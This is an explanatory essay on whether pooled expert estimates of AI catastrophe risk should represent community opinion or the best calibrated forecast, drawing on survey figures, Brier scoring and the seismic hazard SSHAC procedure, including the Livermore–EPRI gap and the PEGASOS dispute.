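# Should pooled expert estimates of AI risk represent the community's opinion or the best calibrated belief?

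## What are the two aims, and why do they differ?

Governments, companies and researchers regularly ask experts how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, or when it will reach some milestone. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so the published probabilities come largely from judgment. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on the largest threats to humanity and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

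Those opinions vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the probabilities that 1,321 AI researchers gave in 2023 for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Well-known individuals differ just as much. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks such a catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

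Readers often see only one number, because most surveys of expert opinion present the median answer as their prediction, as Beard and colleagues note. Chatbots make opinion look even more uniform. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk warns that such systems may convey a consensus that people do not share.

A pooled estimate could be a summary of what informed people think or the best available forecast of the event. A good summary of opinion can be a poor forecast, and vice versa.

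Some of the spread in estimates comes from people answering different questions, not from disagreement. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, collects three researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction: more than 10% within the next decade, about 50% with no time limit, and 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and for 18 of 24 types of risk they put the chance of such harm within five years at 10% or more. Estimates also depend on how fast AI is assumed to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe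 killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

No formula for combining answers can correct for people having answered different questions. But people can still disagree when they answer the same question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists, said 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), said 0.12%.

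### Probability as degree of belief

A probability can be a frequency, meaning how often something happens over many trials. It can also be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something, which that person should revise as evidence comes in. Only the second sense fits an event that has never happened, so *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats experts' probabilities as degrees of belief that new test results can update.

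Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, recently gave a figure of 10% to 20% and, as Scribner reports, also said that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess. These statements are consistent, because a degree of belief can be meaningful even when it rests on very little evidence. According to Beard and colleagues, however, the subjective view of probability does require people to set out their reasons so that others can challenge them.

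Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, define expert elicitation as the use of formal methods to draw out and combine expert judgments, in order to produce probabilities and quantify the uncertainty in them. Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, written for the US nuclear regulator, see a need for expert judgment where data are sparse or do not apply, or where an issue is very uncertain or too complex to model accurately. AI catastrophe meets all of these conditions. But it is also hard to elicit judgments about, because experts with no data to anchor on struggle to give informed answers, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

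A probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. A person who knows that a die is fair still cannot predict the next roll. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. A person who suspects that the die is loaded can roll it a few hundred times to find out. Much of the disagreement over AI catastrophe is epistemic. Experts dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values to use in them.

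### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, it rains about one time in five.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If it rains in a town on 20 of every 100 days, a forecaster who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% on 20 of the days, 12 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 80, 8 of which are wet. These forecasts are also calibrated, and they are far more informative.

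The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, captures both qualities. Write *p* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all the forecasts. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and a person who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. For a single forecast of 70%:

- if the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
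- if it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 20% scores 0.16, and the more informative one scores 0.12. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is *q* but states *p* can expect a score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

### The two aims

Under the community aim, an analyst pools judgments to show where the centre of informed opinion lies, how widely the bulk of it spreads, and how far the credible extremes reach. *Recommendations for PSHA* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) set out this aim for probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA), which estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. It asked analysts to represent the range of technically supportable interpretations across the whole informed community,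 and the credibility each deserves, without requiring the experts to agree.

Under the accuracy aim, an analyst pools judgments to produce the best calibrated and most informative forecast of the event. The analyst includes an expert's view only if it improves that forecast.

Suppose all ten members of one panel say 5%, while on another panel five members say 0% and five say 10%. A simple average gives 5% for both, so the two figures will always earn the same score as forecasts. But the panels hold very different opinions, and a minister who heard only "5%" would not learn that half of the second panel sees no danger.

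Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, start with a similar case, in which three epidemiologists are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. The average is 50%, which none of them believes, but it may still be a sensible forecast. Elkin and Pettigrew list several reasons for combining such views, including briefing a policymaker, checking the group's track record and deciding on the group's behalf. They hold that no single way of pooling suits every purpose. Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that a risk model may be good enough for one use but not for another.

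In practice, people switch between the two aims. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes the goal of elicitation as a single distribution that represents "the current state of expert opinion", which is the community aim. It then recommends using that distribution in a risk model in place of historical data where data are scarce. For that use, the distribution needs to be accurate about the attacks, and it matters little how fairly it represents the experts.

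The aims also differ in what counts as failure. A study that aims to represent the community fails if it omits a view that serious people hold, or gives that view a weight far out of proportion to its standing among them. Events may later go against the centre of opinion without discrediting the study. A study that aims for accuracy fails if its forecasts score badly, even if it treated the participants fairly. Its analysts may drop an eminent expert with a poor forecasting record without harming the study, whereas doing so in a community study could be a serious fault.

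### Raw polls and informed opinion

A raw poll achieves neither aim, though people often take it for the community's view. It reflects only the opinions of those who replied, who may not be typical of the field and may never have examined the evidence.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both before and after. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band before the event to the 60–80% band about an hour later. The median for AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, although Kestin and Soares told their respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Listeners who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the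 ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered theirs.

Kestin and Soares say that their audience selected itself. Both readings were presumably true of those 89 people at the time, but neither measured informed opinion. In the seismic sense, informed opinion means the views experts would hold if all of them had seen the study's data and taken part in its discussions. Because those views are hypothetical, a questionnaire can't measure them directly. An analyst has to construct them, which requires judgment about who counts as informed and which views survive scrutiny.

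### When a whole panel is wrong

Even a perfectly accurate report of expert opinion can be a bad forecast. Suppose a homeowner asks ten builders how long a new kitchen will take, and they all say between six and eight weeks. According to records of past jobs, these firms take, on average, one and a half times as long as they estimate. A faithful report of the builders' opinion is "six to eight weeks, centred on seven", but the best forecast is about ten and a half weeks. No builder gave that figure, so it would be false to present it as their view, but it is the better one to use when deciding when to book the painters.

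Asking more builders would not remove a bias they all share. We can write each estimate as *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the true duration, *b* is the shared bias and *e* is an individual error. As the panel grows, the individual errors tend to cancel, so the average settles at *t* + *b* rather than *t*. The "wisdom of crowds" depends on people making their errors independently, and Beard and colleagues caution that large groups often share biases and that groupthink can reinforce them. If *b* were zero and the errors were independent, the centre of a large informed panel would also be a very good forecast, and the choice of aim would matter much less.

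Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became able to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters on the website Metaculus had predicted in 2021. An accurate summary of those forecasters' opinions would therefore have been badly wrong about when AI could win the Olympiad.

Expert estimates are harder to correct for AI catastrophe. Kestin and Soares name two opposing influences on AI researchers. Close knowledge of the technical difficulties may raise their estimates, while the choice of AI as a career may go with lower ones. The homeowner could correct the builders' estimates because the records showed the size and direction of their bias. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe, so a forecaster may distrust the centre of expert opinion and still have no measured correction to apply.

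### Why a date differs from an extinction

Forecasts of AI milestones can eventually be checked against what happened. For example, a 2021 forecast of the probability that an AI system would win Olympiad gold by 2026 can now be scored. Vaguer milestones need an agreed test. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, the test in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is whether more than half of its own expert panel agree that AGI exists. The median expert expects a majority to agree by 2050. So even a forecast made for accuracy can be about what experts will believe, though it can still be checked.

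A forecast of extinction can never be marked correct, because no one would be left to score it. If humanity is still here in 2100, a person who gave extinction by that date a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and a person who said 20% scores 0.04, where lower is better. But one century of survival cannot show which of them judged the danger better, since both thought survival much more likely. Forecasts can be scored only in futures where people survive, and in every one of those futures the best score goes to whoever said 0%. The question in the 2023 survey has no end date, so survival can never settle it. Beard and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a Metaculus question on human extinction, which could never reward forecasters, and the site asked its users to take part "in good faith".

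Smaller catastrophes would leave survivors who could score the forecasts, but their rarity makes this difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute obtained median expert forecasts for 2030 of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity, which were 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. We can observe only one trial, but we would need about 300 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing an event with a 1% probability at least once.

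Anyone who pursues the accuracy aim on these questions therefore has to rely on people or methods that did well on questions that did resolve. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to establish how success on near-term questions relates to success on distant ones. With the community aim, other researchers can check whether a study left out a serious view without waiting for the event, although they cannot learn from this whether the community is right.

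## How does seismic hazard practice represent an informed community?

Seismic hazard analysts have a detailed written procedure for representing the community's opinion. It grew out of two large studies of American nuclear power plants, both published in 1989, whose hazard estimates differed for the same sites.

The underlying calculation is fairly simple. An analyst lists the sources of earthquakes around a site, such as faults or wider zones where earthquakes occur. For each source, the analyst estimates how many earthquakes it produces per year above some minimum size, such as magnitude 5, and what fraction of them would shake the site harder than a chosen level *a*. The annual rate at which shaking exceeds that level is the sum over all sources:

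rate(*a*) = Σ (earthquakes per year) × (fraction that exceed *a* at the site)

Repeating the sum for many levels of shaking gives a hazard curve. The inputs are hard to determine. Large earthquakes are very rare along much of the eastern seaboard of the United States, and Budnitz and colleagues note that scientists do not understand even the sources of earthquakes there well. Competent experts can interpret the same limited records differently. Each interpretation yields its own hazard curve, and analysts often summarise these curves by their mean or median.

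### The Livermore and EPRI studies

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one of the 1989 studies for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation of the electricity industry, did the other. Their methods differed greatly, according to the Commission's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012). Livermore sent written questionnaires to two panels of experts, one on earthquake sources and one on ground motion, meaning how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. It held no workshops and kept the experts' answers anonymous. EPRI held workshops, gave all its experts the same database and put them into six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist. For ground motion, its own analysts chose and weighted three models, without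 an outside panel.

The two studies had 56 sites in common. Livermore's mean hazard was systematically higher for shaking with an annual probability between one in 10,000 and one in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a nuclear plant's seismic risk. The medians were much closer together. The gap between the means affected policy, and for several years nobody could fully explain it.

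One cause was that one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts gave assessments well outside the range of the other four. Livermore averaged across the panel, so this expert had a large effect on the mean. An extreme value affects a mean far more than a median.

Another cause lay in how experts described the frequency of earthquakes. Seismologists commonly use the formula log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bM*, where *N* is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude *M* or greater. (This *a* is a different quantity from the level of shaking above.) Suppose that the records fit two pairs of values equally well: *a* = 3 with *b* = 0.8, or *a* = 4 with *b* = 1. Both pairs give 0.1 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per year, or one a decade. If an analyst treats *a* and *b* as independent, however, two more combinations enter the calculation:

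- *a* = 4 with *b* = 0.8 gives one such earthquake every year;
- *a* = 3 with *b* = 1 gives one every hundred years.

Neither fits the records. With equal weight on all four combinations, the median rate is still 0.1 per year, but the mean rises to about 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the failure to link *a* and *b* was an important contributor to the real gap, and it later updated the Livermore results for this reason.

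Livermore also revised its treatment of ground motion in 1993, but the two studies still differed. That year the commission, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted the committee to settle the differences, but it decided that a better procedure for future studies would be more useful.

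Its most important conclusion was that the differences between hazard studies came more from procedure than from earth science. Responsibility for the results had often been so divided that nobody could defend them. Experts had too few chances to question each other face to face, and they often finished their assessments without seeing what these implied for the hazard. Analysts had decided to weight experts equally before knowing whether that made sense. They also had not said whether the pooled result should represent the panel or the wider field, so they had no principled way to handle an outlier.

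### The community as the target

Budnitz and colleagues made it a basic principle that the inputs to a hazard study must rest on "the composite distribution of views represented in the appropriate scientific community". Hundreds or even thousands of scientists may work on an issue, so no study can bring them all together. The analyst instead treats a panel as a sample of the community or, in a smaller study, relies on the literature and a few conversations. Budnitz and colleagues call this analyst, formally the integrator, the expert "pollster" of the community, but the integrator has to estimate what the community would think if it were informed, rather than record what it thinks now.

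The result should have a center, a body and a range. For the largest earthquake that a fault can produce, an integrator might conclude that an informed community would center on magnitude 7.0, put most of its probability between 6.7 and 7.3 (the body), and regard anything below 6.3 or above 7.7 as not credible (outside the range). These figures describe epistemic uncertainty about the fault's maximum magnitude.

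Budnitz and colleagues argue that public policy should rest on the judgment of the informed scientific community as a whole rather than any one expert or panel. Their committee also had a practical reason, since it wanted results that would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. If a result depends on the opinions of a few individuals, a new panel can overturn it without any new evidence.

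To match the goal of representing the informed community, the committee defined success as different groups applying the procedure independently and getting results that overlap within their uncertainty bands. This criterion tests reproducibility, so it can't detect an error that the whole community shares.

The committee also said that the integrator may not just average other people's inputs. Someone has to take intellectual responsibility for the pooled distribution and be able to explain and defend it. In a study with a panel, the experts share that responsibility, and each remains answerable for their own assessment.

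### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The committee separated several jobs that earlier studies had mixed together. A proponent argues for a hypothesis or model, as scientists ordinarily do. An evaluator considers all the competing hypotheses, questions their proponents and judges how credible each hypothesis is. A resource expert, such as a geologist who has mapped the faults near the site, supplies knowledge of a particular dataset or method. An integrator combines the evaluations into a distribution that represents the community.

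One person may take on more than one of these roles during a study, as long as everyone knows which role the person is playing at the time. In a hazard study for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada, the organisers handed out hats labelled with the roles.

The separation matters because if each panel member is a proponent who puts all their weight on their own model, the pooled result depends heavily on who was invited. Evaluators spread their weight over all the credible models, so replacing one evaluator with another should change the result much less. The committee saw signs of this in its trial workshops on ground motion. Even after long discussion, the experts disagreed about which single model they would use, but they gave remarkably similar weights when asked to consider the whole range of models.

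This also changes what it means for a panel to agree. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus:

- everyone accepts the same model or the same value;
- everyone holds the same probability distribution;
- everyone agrees that a certain distribution represents the panel;
- everyone agrees that a certain distribution represents the whole scientific community.

The committee sought the last kind and thought it might be the easiest to reach, since people who disagree about the science can still agree on how divided their field is. It warned against pushing experts to agree on the science itself, because a group may then settle on a view that reflects negotiation or a strong personality, and understate the uncertainty.

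Choosing the panel is therefore a large part of the work. The committee recommended formal nominations and written criteria for choosing and removing experts. At Yucca Mountain, the organisers required members to give up the role of proponent and to explain their positions in open workshops. They could consider removing a member who backed one theory and excluded all others, repeatedly arrived unprepared, or was hostile to colleagues. An expert with strong commitments could still present arguments to the panel as a proponent, but without an evaluator's weight.

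### The two stages of elicitation

In the most elaborate form of the process, specialists in elicitation first train panel members to express judgments as probabilities and warn them about common biases, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. Each member then answers two sets of questions.

In stage one, each expert reviews the full range of data, models and proponents' arguments, then gives their own best estimate and the uncertainty around it. A ground-motion panel might estimate how hard the ground will typically shake 10 kilometres from a magnitude 6 earthquake. The organisers show the panel everyone's answers, the members discuss them, and anyone may revise their own. Some disagreements disappear at this point because two experts discover that they had defined distance differently or used different data.

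In stage two, each expert estimates the average and the uncertainty that the whole informed community would report if all its members had gone through the same exercise. An expert can reasonably hold one view in stage one and report another in stage two. Budnitz and colleagues imagine an expert who says that they can defend their own estimate, although it is lower than the community's.

The integrator can use the second set of answers to check whether the panel is a biased sample. Suppose five experts give stage-one estimates of shaking that average 0.30 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity, but in stage two most of them put the community's average near 0.25 g. They apparently think the panel is more pessimistic than its field. If the aim is to represent the community, that is a reason to lower the pooled estimate towards 0.25 g. An analyst aiming for accuracy would first have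 to ask whether the panel or the field was more likely to be right.

In stage two, experts can misjudge their colleagues. The committee itself expected that most experts would need a new way of thinking to assess the community's position. Nobody can check their answers either, because the community they are describing has never met.

### When experts get unequal weights

The committee wanted integrators to use the simplest defensible way of combining views. If the panel truly agrees on a distribution to represent the community, the integrator uses it. If not, the next choice is to weight the experts equally. This spares the integrator from naming a best expert, which is hard to defend before a regulator.

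Budnitz and colleagues hold that equal weights are appropriate only if the experts are equally credible and are either independent of each other, which is virtually impossible, or overlap to the same degree in the data and models they rely on. Careful selection and shared information are meant to create these conditions. If the aim is to represent the community, the panel must also be an unbiased sample of the field.

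Their arithmetic shows what happens when that condition fails. Suppose four members of a five-person panel hold views typical of the field, while the fifth insists on a model that nobody else accepts. Equal weighting gives the fifth member 20%. If four more experts join, each matching one of the typical four, the lone proponent's weight falls to 11%, while each typical position has 22%. In general, doubling the other members of an *n*-person panel reduces the proponent's weight from 1/*n* to 1/(2*n* − 1). That weight keeps shrinking as the imagined panel grows towards the size of the real community.

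Budnitz and colleagues apply this to an earlier study in which one expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, could strike throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, such an expert's view gets a fifth of the weight, and an integrator representing only the panel would have no good grounds for reducing that. But the expert might concede that no more than one in a hundred seismicity specialists would agree. An integrator representing the community can then give that view a weight of 1/100.

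The committee regarded changing an expert's weight as a rare step. The integrator should first check whether the weight materially affects the hazard estimate and leave it alone if it doesn't. The expert should have every opportunity to argue to the panel and the reviewers that the position is representative. Where fixed weights seem artificial, the integrator may draw a pooled distribution by judgment and explain it. For example, if two experts disagree because one relies on disputed evidence, the integrator might discount that evidence at low values, where it is probably irrelevant, and allow for it at moderate ones.

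An expert's weight depends on whether their position represents the field, which Budnitz and colleagues explicitly distinguish from whether it is correct. An expert who was alone in holding the right view would receive a small weight, and the study would still have met its aim. Such an expert has some protection, because the committee reserved the word "outlier" for someone who departs far from the panel and can't support that position with solid data or reasoning. A lone expert with good evidence should, in principle, persuade some of the other evaluators and so gain weight through their assessments.

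### Study levels, workshops and peer review

Few projects can afford a full panel. Budnitz and colleagues therefore defined four levels of study and let the project leader choose a level for each technical issue, according to how much it affects the hazard, how contentious it is and how much money is available.

| Level | Who makes the assessment | How other experts' views enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator (one person or a small team) | Through the literature and the integrator's own experience |
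| 2 | A technical integrator | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts |
| 3 | A technical integrator | The integrator brings proponents and resource experts together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, under a technical facilitator/integrator | Panel members question proponents and each other, and the facilitator combines their assessments |

They illustrate the levels with an imaginary bridge in southeastern Illinois. In a Level 1 study, the integrator reads earlier hazard studies and research on the region's prehistoric earthquakes. In a Level 2 study, the integrator also calls a geologist who thinks large earthquakes strike the area every 250 to 500 years, asks how certain the dates are, and finds out what others think of the claim. If federal funding depends on that claim, the project leader might order a Level 3 workshop on it and leave everything else at Level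 1.

The goal at all four levels is to represent the informed community. This applies even to an integrator working alone from published papers, though a panel would provide more assurance of success. The committee allowed small studies to accept more uncertainty, but required every study to describe its uncertainty honestly.

The committee wrote mostly about Level 4, but Level 3 became much more prominent in later practice. In 2004 EPRI completed a study of ground motion in central and eastern North America, the first that its organisers openly called Level 3. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the invited experts went on acting as proponents because nobody had made them responsible for the final model. Later Level 3 studies used larger integration teams, whose members all had to consider the wider community's views and share ownership of the result.

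By 2012 the commission had also settled on three workshops for Level 3 and Level 4 studies. The first covers the significant issues and the available data. The second covers alternative interpretations, and proponents of competing models can present and defend them there. Between the second and third, the evaluators build preliminary models and analysts run trial calculations. The third workshop gives the evaluators feedback on what their models imply, so they can see which judgments most affect the hazard estimate and correct any they did not intend. The Livermore experts had received very little feedback of this kind.

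Peer reviewers provide the main outside check. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish a late-stage review, done when the work is nearly finished, from a participatory review, in which reviewers follow the study throughout. They call a late review a gamble, since a serious fault found at the end may mean redoing much of the work. Participatory reviewers can get problems corrected during the study, but they may lose some of their objectivity. The committee strongly recommended participatory review of the process in its most complex studies, and thought it close to essential where a single integrator does the whole assessment.

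Reviewers examine both the science and the process, and part of their job is to make sure the study includes the diversity of views in the field. They can therefore notice if it leaves out a serious view, but the earthquake record is too short for them to check whether the final probabilities are right.

### From the community's views to defensible interpretations

In 1997 the committee described its target as the range of "technically supportable interpretations" across the whole informed technical community. Under that wording, a view should have technical support and the distribution should match the community. The official emphasis has since moved towards technical support. In its 2012 guidelines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still headed its discussion of the goal with the center, body and range of the "informed technical community". Its *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC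 Hazard Studies*, published in 2018 for use in all future studies, changed the corresponding heading to the center, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", which are readings of the evidence that survive challenge in the study.

Problems with the older wording help explain why a new one was attractive. If the target is a community, an integrator has to worry about sampling, and the commission's 2012 account lists several ways a panel can be a bad sample. Its members are not drawn at random, they know the data unequally well, they have different motives, and they influence each other. The committee also had to ask how many proponents a panel would need to cover everyone's views. That question has no good answer when the population is experts as they would be after a study that most of them will never join. If the target is an interpretation instead, reviewers can examine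 it by asking what data support it, what objections it faced and why the team gave it the weight it did.

The commission divides a SSHAC study into evaluation and integration. Evaluators assemble the relevant data, models and methods, judge their quality and hear the arguments for and against them. Integrators then build a model that amounts to "a defensible expression of knowledge and uncertainty". This is usually a logic tree, whose branches are the alternative models and values, each with a weight. The commission advises against calling the process expert elicitation, because decision analysts use that term for procedures without the shared databases, workshops and mutual challenge of a SSHAC study. It has since published separate guidance on expert elicitation, by Xing and Morrow.

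In many cases the two wordings of the target should lead to much the same distribution. Suppose that 100 specialists work on a region and only ten have read a new study of prehistoric earthquakes that points to a higher hazard. A raw poll might find ten in favour of the higher figure. The 1997 target already requires the integrator to imagine all 100 reading and discussing the study, after which perhaps 60 would accept its conclusion. A team that weighs defensible interpretations might also give the higher figure a weight of about 60%. Weighing the arguments and estimating how many people they would persuade give similar results if good arguments persuade informed people.

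The two targets lead to different weights when a model's support among experts doesn't match the strength of the arguments for it. Many experts may keep a familiar model out of habit, even after hearing objections they cannot answer. Under the older target, the integrator should give the model a weight that reflects their support, but under the newer one it may deserve little or none. A new hypothesis with a single proponent may withstand every challenge, and under the newer target it could receive substantial weight as a defensible interpretation, despite its tiny share of the community. The 1/100 rule for lone experts therefore fits the newer target less well, because it depends on how many experts hold a view.

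The community still has a strong influence under the newer wording. It produces the data, models and methods that the team evaluates, and supplies the evaluators, proponents and reviewers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects integrators to give due consideration to the views of scientists outside the project, and says regulators want assurance that a study has captured the technical community's knowledge and uncertainty. Even a sound interpretation is unlikely to enter the study if nobody in the field has proposed it.

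The change brings the SSHAC process somewhat closer to the accuracy aim, since the weights now depend more on evidence than on how many people hold a view. But its designers did not build it to score experts on past forecasts or to correct a bias that the whole field shares. A team weighs arguments from people in its own field to decide what is defensible.

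## Has the seismic approach produced trustworthy estimates?

Analysts have followed the SSHAC guidelines in dozens of projects since the late 1990s, so we can check whether regulators accepted the estimates, whether later studies of the same site reproduced them, and whether the estimates fit the earthquakes on record. An estimate that passes the first two checks can still be wrong.

### The National Research Council's review

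The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, convened a panel to review the SSHAC committee's work. In *Summary and Conclusions* (National Academies Press, 1997), the panel endorsed the committee's main message, that careful choice of experts and skilful facilitation of their discussions improve a hazard study. The committee's trial workshops on ground motion impressed the panel. Experts agreed so broadly by the end of the second workshop that the panel thought a standard ground-motion model for the eastern United States was achievable.

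The panel was less confident about the aim of representing the community's opinion. It doubted that experts can reliably judge what all their informed colleagues would think about every relevant issue, as they must in the second stage of elicitation. It also advised readers to treat the committee's formulas for combining opinions as examples, and suggested that using judgment instead may be at least as valid.

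The panel raises a more technical objection in its chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press). The committee wanted the final results to show the epistemic uncertainty of the informed community. The panel replied that the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the type of model an analyst chooses, even when the state of knowledge is the same.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose nobody knows which of ten possible faults in a region is active. One analyst treats earthquakes as random across the region and calculates a one in 10,000 annual probability of severe shaking at the site. This analyst counts all the uncertainty as chance, and so reports a single figure. Another analyst models the faults separately. If the fault beneath the site is active, the annual probability is one in 1,000, and otherwise it is practically zero. The mean is still one in 10,000,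 but the median is close to zero and the range is wide.

The body and range of a hazard study therefore partly reflect modelling style. The panel warned that any decision based on the median or other percentiles depends on an essentially arbitrary choice, while the mean is much less sensitive to that choice. The panel instead proposed calculating each expert's mean hazard separately and showing how much those means differ. A plant's owner could then see how the decision would change if a different expert made it.

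This spread also roughly indicates how the mean might change in future. If a later study raises the estimated hazard above a legal limit, the owner may have to strengthen the plant at great cost, while a lower estimate brings only modest gains. The panel conceded that present disagreement is an imperfect guide, because new evidence may not support any current expert's view.

### The dispute over PEGASOS

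PEGASOS, which finished in 2004, was the first Level 4 study outside the United States. It covered Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites. Four teams assessed earthquake sources, five experts assessed ground motion, and another panel assessed how the soil at each site would alter the shaking.

The mean hazard from PEGASOS was higher than in studies from about 15 years earlier. Nagra, the Swiss radioactive waste cooperative that managed the project, traced most of the increase to faults in the older work, which had mishandled the random variability of ground motion and contained a calculation error. The plant owners, who had paid for the project, blamed the SSHAC process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission thinks the owners had not followed the project closely enough to understand it, partly because the peer reviewers reported to the Swiss regulator rather than to the project's managers.

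The main critic was J.-U. Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen nuclear plant. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, Klügel (2005) argued that logic trees and the SSHAC procedures together allow an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties", and that this can greatly overstate the hazard in areas with few earthquakes.

Some arithmetic shows how accumulation could raise the mean. Suppose that the logarithm of the estimated hazard follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The mean hazard is then exp(σ²/2) times the median. Independent uncertainties add their variances, so:

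- one uncertainty with σ = 1 puts the mean at about 1.6 times the median;
- four such uncertainties give σ² = 4 and put the mean at about 7.4 times the median.

The median stays the same throughout. The higher mean is a mistake only if the uncertainties are not real or not independent. It will be too high if experts count the same uncertainty twice, or combine values that cannot occur together, as happened with *a* and *b* in the Livermore study. A designer ought to allow for uncertainties that are real and independent.

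Klügel also complained that the resulting distributions were too flat to guide a decision. In a lecture that February, *Expert Judgement Methods* (Klügel, 2005), he compared the decision maker to Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not choose between two bales of hay. He argued that if the final curve is nearly flat, an analyst might as well ask experts for an upper and a lower limit and treat every value in between as equally likely, which would be much cheaper.

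Klügel's most basic objection was to using opinion without an empirical check. He held that technical decisions can rely on expert judgment only if someone could, at least in principle, compare it with observations and correct it. He took this principle from Roger Cooke, a specialist in expert judgment whose method weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Klügel argued that widespread belief in a statement does not indicate that it is true, although he allowed that people's beliefs may matter more than the truth in political decisions. He was judging PEGASOS by whether its estimates were accurate, so even a perfect account of the community's views would not have satisfied him.

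Klügel reported that the preliminary PEGASOS results had failed all of his benchmark tests. Musson, Toro and eight colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it*, replied that these tests validated nothing, because they were separate hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, and their differing answers had no particular significance. They also called some of Klügel's arguments about uncertainty misconceived and objected that he had attacked the study before its report was public.

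The reply is persuasive about the benchmarks, because a disagreement between two models doesn't by itself show which is wrong. But discrediting Klügel's tests doesn't establish that PEGASOS was accurate.

Budnitz, Cornell and Morris, three members of the original SSHAC committee, also responded in a *Comment* (2005), and Klügel published answers to both groups. In its 2012 guidelines, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats his conclusion as refuted. Most of those involved had a stake in the dispute. Klügel's employer ran one of the plants, Musson's co-authors included two technical leaders of PEGASOS, and Budnitz, Cornell and Morris had helped design the procedure.

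### What the refinement project changed

The Swiss regulator, now called ENSI, took a more favourable view of PEGASOS than the owners did. ENSI's *Verfügung* (2016), a formal order to a plant operator, repeats its earlier judgment that the study met the requirements of the method and in some respects set a new standard. But ENSI also found the range of uncertainty quite large and thought further investigation could reduce it. In 2008 the operators began the PEGASOS Refinement Project, with new site measurements, an updated earthquake catalogue and newer ground-motion models.

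The project's leaders, Abrahamson and Coppersmith, responded to ENSI's criticisms in *Position on the ENSI late stage review observations of the PRP* (2015). They report that the median hazard stayed very close to that of PEGASOS while the range narrowed, and they credit the narrowing mainly to the work on ground motion and site response.

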